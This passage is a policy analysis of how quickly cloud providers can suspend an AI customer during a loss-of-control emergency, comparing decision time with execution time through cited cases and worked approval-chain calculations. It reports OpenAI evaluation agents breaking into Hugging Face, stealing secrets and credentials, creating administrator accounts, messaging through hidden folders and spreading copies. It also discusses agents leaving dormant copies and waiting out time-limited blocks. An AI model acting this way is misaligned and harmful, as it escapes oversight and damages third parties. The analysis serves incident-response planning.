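A year before the Anthropic order, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and practice escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments keep better track of computing resources. The report warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. None of its main recommendations names an official who could order a cloud provider to stop a customer.

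The proposals since then mostly leave the same gap. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing, ten days before Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. A 269-page draft bill that two members of Congress published on June 4 would require reporting and independent verification from large developers, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards). It would score how much a technique helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures immediately against the most serious jailbreaks. The scale would help an analyst judge a report like Amazon's, but it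 is a plan for developers.

Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set by statute. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate a model's risk, which of them decide whether to restrict it, and how a company can challenge the decision. Since the senators had to ask, a cloud provider's overnight staff probably wouldn't know whom to call either.

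### Whether a provider should wait for an order

A government order has several advantages. It protects the provider if the customer sues, and it keeps a provider that competes with the customer from appearing to act out of self-interest. The government may also have intelligence that the provider lacks. And it can order several clouds to act at once, which no provider can do. This could matter a great deal if an AI company's agents had copied themselves elsewhere.

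A government order may be wrong, and the provider usually can't tell. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, which arrived during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the two were connected. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A provider that cuts off customers only when officials tell it to would carry out the order whichever motive was behind it.

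Waiting for an order also takes time. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, even though several companies were calling and senior officials were keen to act. In the 2 a.m. case, a delay that long would leave the agents breaking into other companies' networks while officials who knew less about the traffic than the engineer worked out which law applied. The standard contracts already let the provider block the attacking machines, so it shouldn't wait for an order.

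Waiting makes more sense when the danger is disputed and nobody is yet being harmed, as with Fable 5. The provider probably can't judge by itself whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and removing the model from one cloud would achieve little while other clouds still sold it. The provider can give its evidence to the developer at once, and to the government too if the risk is serious enough.

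The most difficult case for a provider is the one Anthropic faced at 1 p.m. on June 12, when officials demanded a shutdown by phone before issuing an order. A provider that complies has acted voluntarily and may have to defend that to its customer, while one that refuses may get something harsher a few hours later. It could ask for the demand and its legal basis in writing, and offer a smaller step in the meantime, such as pausing new sign-ups for the service. It could also ask the officials exactly which users worry them. Spending an hour on that question might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but only if Anthropic already had a way to identify them.

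## Is human decision time the slowest step?

Letting an engineer block a customer without asking makes sense only if waiting for permission takes up much of the time in an emergency. The rationale is that shortening decision time (the wait for an authorized order) would stop a dangerous workload sooner than shortening execution time (the shutdown that follows).

This claim is narrower than saying that people are the slowest part of the process, and it could be true even if detection or assessment took longer than the decision. It also depends on how much time a provider could save on a step, which may be less than the time the step takes. If a shutdown takes ten minutes, better engineering can save ten minutes at most.

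### What the documented cases record

The table gives durations for seven cases. Companies rarely say when they had enough evidence, so most rows combine assessment and decision in one figure.

| Case | Detection | Assessment and decision together | Decision alone | Execution | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler | Not known | 53 days | Perhaps 3 days | Not known | Not restored |
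| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | About 3 years | Up to 50 days | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Colonial Pipeline | Not known | About 1 hour | Not known | 15 minutes | Not known |
| Google's June 2025 outage | Under 2 minutes | Under 10 minutes | Not known | About 30 minutes | Up to 2 hours in one large region |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | About 8 days | 5 hours 34 minutes | Not known | 10 days to the last known copy | Not known |
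| US order to Anthropic | About 2 days | About 1 day | About 4 hours 20 minutes | Up to 4 hours 40 minutes | 19 days for Fable 5, including about 1 day after the government lifted the order |
| Google and Railway | Not known | None reported, because software acted | None reported | Not known | 9 hours 29 minutes |

The eight days of detection in the OpenAI row run from July 11, when the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face, to the alert on July 19. The Google outage row uses the company's own times, and TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) also quotes them.

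Only four rows have figures for both deciding and carrying out the decision. Deciding took longer at Colonial and in the Anthropic case. Carrying out the decision took longer at OpenAI and in Google's outage, where engineers had almost nothing to approve. Colonial is the closest to a suspension, because its staff chose to stop something that other people depended on. Stopping 5,500 miles of pipeline took them about a quarter as long as the time between finding the ransom note and starting the shutdown.

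The Anthropic case has the most usable figure for decision time alone, measured from the officials' 1 p.m. phone call, reported by Axios, to the letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Some of that time was spent on frantic calls, described in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), in which Anthropic told the White House that other available models could easily produce the same results. Anthropic hasn't said when it decided to comply, so the execution figure may also include Anthropic's own decision time.

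The Parler and Microsoft cases took weeks, but for most of that time nobody at either provider was treating the matter as an emergency. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how long an urgent decision takes in the middle of the night.

There appears to be no public case of a hyperscaler suspending a large AI developer in an emergency. Railway is a hosting company, and Google suspended it by mistake. The order to Anthropic took down two models but left the company's rented computing running. Herrera and Nolan also report that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, its restricted model, after a government request. Their source said Anthropic acted quickly but did not give any times.

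A US rule from November 2026 requires data centers to have a license to give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license, so the rule has little to do with emergencies.

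The claim is therefore an inference from cases that each differ from the real thing in some important way.

### A worked emergency

Suppose that in the 2 a.m. case the provider receives the first report after 30 minutes, and its staff take another 45 minutes to match the logs to the machines. They then need approval from a trust-and-safety manager, a lawyer, the incident commander and an executive, who each take 20 minutes, one after another. The shutdown takes ten minutes. These figures are invented, but none is extreme.

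| Arrangement | Detection | Assessment | Decision | Execution | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four approvals in series | 30 | 45 | 80 | 10 | 165 |
| Four approvals at the same time | 30 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 105 |
| One delegated decision | 30 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Four approvals in series, execution halved | 30 | 45 | 80 | 5 | 160 |

Delegating the decision saves 75 minutes, while halving execution time saves five. Execution would have to take 150 minutes for halving it to save as much as delegation. Once the provider has delegated the decision, assessment takes up half of the remaining time, so the provider should look there for the next saving.

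The 105-minute figure is optimistic, because it assumes that every approver takes exactly 20 minutes. When staff need all four answers, they have to wait for the slowest person. Suppose instead that the waits average 20 minutes but vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, in which someone who hasn't answered yet is no more likely to answer in the next minute than at the start. The expected wait for the last of four independent answers is

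20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 42 minutes,

which brings the total to about 127. If any one of the four could decide alone, the expected wait for the first answer would be 20 ÷ 4, or five minutes. That happens to match the delegated decision in the table.

A provider that won't delegate the decision can still save time by calling approvers earlier. If the engineer starts calling the four approvers when the first report arrives, the 80 minutes of calls overlap with the 45 minutes of assessment, and the total falls from 165 minutes to 120. But the provider will sometimes wake an executive for a false alarm, such as a forgotten security test.

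OpenAI's timeline gives some idea of how much a 75-minute difference matters when the attackers are AI agents. At 16:07 UTC on July 11, an agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. By 17:58, agents were running commands on several servers and had collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems. They found a private key for its code repositories at 19:32 and a key to its corporate network at 20:18. If the response had started at 16:07, the 90-minute version would have ended at 17:37, before the 17:58 entry. The 165-minute version would have ended at 18:52, after the agents had spread but before they had either key.

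Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so no response that day could have been that fast. The agents had also obtained some Hugging Face credentials that morning, so even the faster response would have come after some of the damage.

### Why approval chains are fragile

A chain of approvals can also fail to produce an answer at all. Suppose that the provider can reach each approver within 15 minutes with probability 0.9, and that one person's availability tells you nothing about another's. The probability of reaching all four is

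0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

so on about one night in three at least one approver is missing. If the provider instead authorizes four deputies, any one of whom may decide, it fails only when it can't reach any of them:

1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999.

Both cases involve the same four people with the same phones. The only difference is whether the provider needs all four or any one of them.

Making each approver more reliable doesn't help the chain much. To reach all four 99% of the time, the provider would have to reach each one about 99.75% of the time, which is difficult when they may be asleep. Adding deputies is easier. If each of the four roles has a deputy who can also be reached 90% of the time, the provider can fill each role 99% of the time and all four about 96% of the time.

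These figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others', which is least likely to hold in an emergency. At night, everyone who lives near headquarters is asleep at the same time. If the chance of reaching each person falls to 0.6, a chain that requires all four people succeeds only 13% of the time. At least one of four deputies still answers about 97% of the time, but that is well below 99.99%.

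A shared failure can make everyone unreachable at once. Suppose the paging system is down in 2% of emergencies, perhaps because it runs on the cloud that is in trouble. The chance of failing to reach any deputy then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 50. The chain's success rate barely changes, from 66% to 64%, because it already failed often for ordinary reasons. Adding more deputies would not help with the 2%, so once a provider has three or four, it should focus on how it reaches them.

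A shared failure of this kind delayed Google's first public notice of its June 2025 outage, according to the company's report, as quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025). A provider should choose deputies in different time zones and shouldn't rely on its own cloud to reach them.

Deputies can also all fail to answer because each assumes another will. Calling them in a fixed order, and moving on after two or three minutes without a reply, makes it clear whose turn it is. This is slower than calling all four at once if the first two are asleep.

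The right person may hear about a problem by luck. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned the weakness his researchers had found in Fable 5. The officials suggested he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. If the call had been scheduled for a week later, the report might have taken much longer to reach anyone who could act on it.

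### How quickly on-call staff respond

Most published response times are for on-call engineers. Google's engineers were working on the June 2025 outage within two minutes. Congdon thought that was fast, but noted that a worldwide failure was bound to get people's attention quickly. At Railway, Khanduri and De Arkland recorded that on-call engineers identified Google's suspension as the cause nine minutes after the first failed checks. OpenAI reported that a person began reviewing one alert in September 2026 within three minutes.

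None of these figures covers a lawyer or an executive at night, though a suspension might have to wait for one. They also aren't a fair sample, because companies chose which incidents to describe. The 20 minutes per approval in the worked example is therefore an assumption, like the 0.9, and a provider should replace it with times from its own drills.

OpenAI has set explicit time limits since the July incident. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged may end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

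The second 30-minute limit probably matters most, because it settles what happens when staff are unsure. On July 19 it would have required staff to pause something by about 12:33 UTC, five hours before they did. In the hours that followed, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a system where OpenAI stores them. They also took control of the machine running their isolated environment and created an administrator account.

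A rule to pause the activity doesn't help much until someone has identified it, though, and the July 19 alert didn't show which evaluation was responsible. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type, which would let staff stop a whole category without finding the specific evaluation. A cloud provider can similarly block a customer's traffic, because it knows from the network addresses which customer is involved even when it can't tell which program is.

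### When detection takes longest

Detection is the longest step in several rows of the table. OpenAI took about eight days to notice what its agents were doing outside the company, and Microsoft learned of Unit 8200's phone-call archive from a newspaper, roughly three years after the archive began. An executive's 20 minutes are arguably a minor problem by comparison.

Detection is often the slowest step, but that doesn't affect the comparison between decision and execution. A provider that wants to respond faster should improve detection as well as decision-making. Engineers will usually build the monitoring, while lawyers and executives agree on who may act.

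Faster detection also makes decisions a larger share of the total time. In the worked example, four approvals in series take up 48% of the total, and they would take up 57% if monitoring cut detection from 30 minutes to five. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning in July, but such a warning helps only if someone acts on it in time.

A cloud provider has less control over detection than OpenAI does, because it often learns of an attack from the victims. But it controls how long a complaint waits in a queue and who can approve each action.

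### When staff decide quickly and wrongly

On June 27, OpenAI's responders advised that the hacking test could continue, a judgment that turned out to be wrong. As far as the company's report shows, they weren't waiting for anyone's approval. A faster decision would not have helped, and giving the responders more authority might only have let them make the same mistake with more confidence.

Their response eight days later supports this reading. On July 5, they came to believe they had a serious break-in and took the affected service offline the same day. They had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening a security incident.

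This objection most weakens the practical advice that usually follows from the claim, which is to delegate authority, because delegation removes delay but doesn't prevent misjudgment. The claim that deciding takes longer than execution still holds, since a faster shutdown tool would not have helped people who had decided not to shut anything down.

Defaulting to a pause can help when responders misjudge an alert, a problem that extra authority can't fix. Under OpenAI's new rule, the June responders would have had to show that the alert was a false positive to avoid a pause. Agents were scanning the internal network, so the rule would have favored a pause. Tired staff might still have called the alert a false positive because the behavior came from a test.

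Staff also need to know what they are looking for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no common definition of "loss of control" over AI in the literature. They warn that this could make early warnings hard to identify and encourage false alarms over lesser events. Their scheme grades events by how much harm they cause and how hard they are to stop, and they call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. The grades are more useful to policymakers comparing scenarios than to an on-call engineer, who doesn't yet know how harmful an event will be or how hard it will be to stop. A trigger that staff can check, like the one for a traffic block, is easier to apply.

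### When copies are hard to find

OpenAI took ten days after the first stops to shut down the last known version of the model family involved. If "stopped" means that every copy has stopped, execution took more than 40 times as long as assessment and decision combined, and the case is evidence against the claim that human decision time is the slowest step.

Some of the ten days were spent on decisions to widen the stop, but OpenAI's account doesn't clearly separate the time spent deciding from the time spent searching. Responders also had to remove what the agents had left behind, and no approval could speed up that work. In the first hours of July 20, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used to exchange messages.

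A cloud provider could avoid most of that search by suspending the customer's whole account, but this wouldn't reach copies that had already left its cloud. The provider can limit the number of those copies only by acting before the agents make them, so a slow decision also makes execution take longer. Going by the Irish Examiner's account, Unit 8200's archive had probably left Microsoft's data center weeks before the suspension.

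Copies also affect when the provider can safely lift a suspension. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containing an AI system from eliminating the threat, and argues that lifting containment before eliminating the threat would put everyone back where they started. An AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies on other devices and wait for the restrictions to ease. If the customer's agents could do this, the provider would have to keep the account suspended while someone searched for copies, and it might take days to be reasonably sure that the search was complete.

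### When the account is very large

A large AI company may rent tens of thousands of chips in several regions, and no provider has published how long it takes to stop that many. The ten minutes in the worked example could be far too low. Even Google's red button, which turned off only one feature, took about half an hour to prepare and roll out.

If stopping the AI company took an hour, halving that time would save 30 minutes, still less than half of what delegation saves in the example. Execution would have to take more than two and a half hours before halving it saved more time than delegation. If the provider has already delegated the decision, it has almost no decision time left to save, so it should work on its shutdown tools next, assuming its assessment is also fast.

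The Railway case suggests that suspending a whole account can take effect quickly, even for a big customer. Khanduri and De Arkland recorded the first failed checks at 22:10 and dashboard errors one minute later. These times reflect only what Railway could see, and nobody outside Google knows when its software started the suspension.

Staff may also delay part of a shutdown deliberately. They may want to copy the machines' memory as evidence before stopping them, or let the customer save a training run that cost millions of dollars. Counting this time as technical would be misleading, because people choose these delays during the emergency. If the provider has already blocked the machines' traffic, staff can take an hour to finish the shutdown.

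### When events move faster than people

Gruetzemacher notes that certain kinds of AI loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Hugging Face had somewhat longer, because the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. A quicker or better-prepared group of agents could presumably do it in less time.

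If so, decision time would be the slowest step, but cutting it to five minutes would not be enough. For accidents, such as automated systems that set each other off, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops prepared in advance and designed to reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. When an AI system is deliberately evading control, he recommends progressively stronger measures that people authorize and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

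A provider seeing hostile traffic at 2 a.m. can't tell whether it comes from a runaway program or an agent trying to escape control. It can reasonably let software block a few machines in either case. The difference matters more when the block is due to end. A block that lifts automatically after ten minutes would suit a runaway program, but an agent could wait for it to lift.
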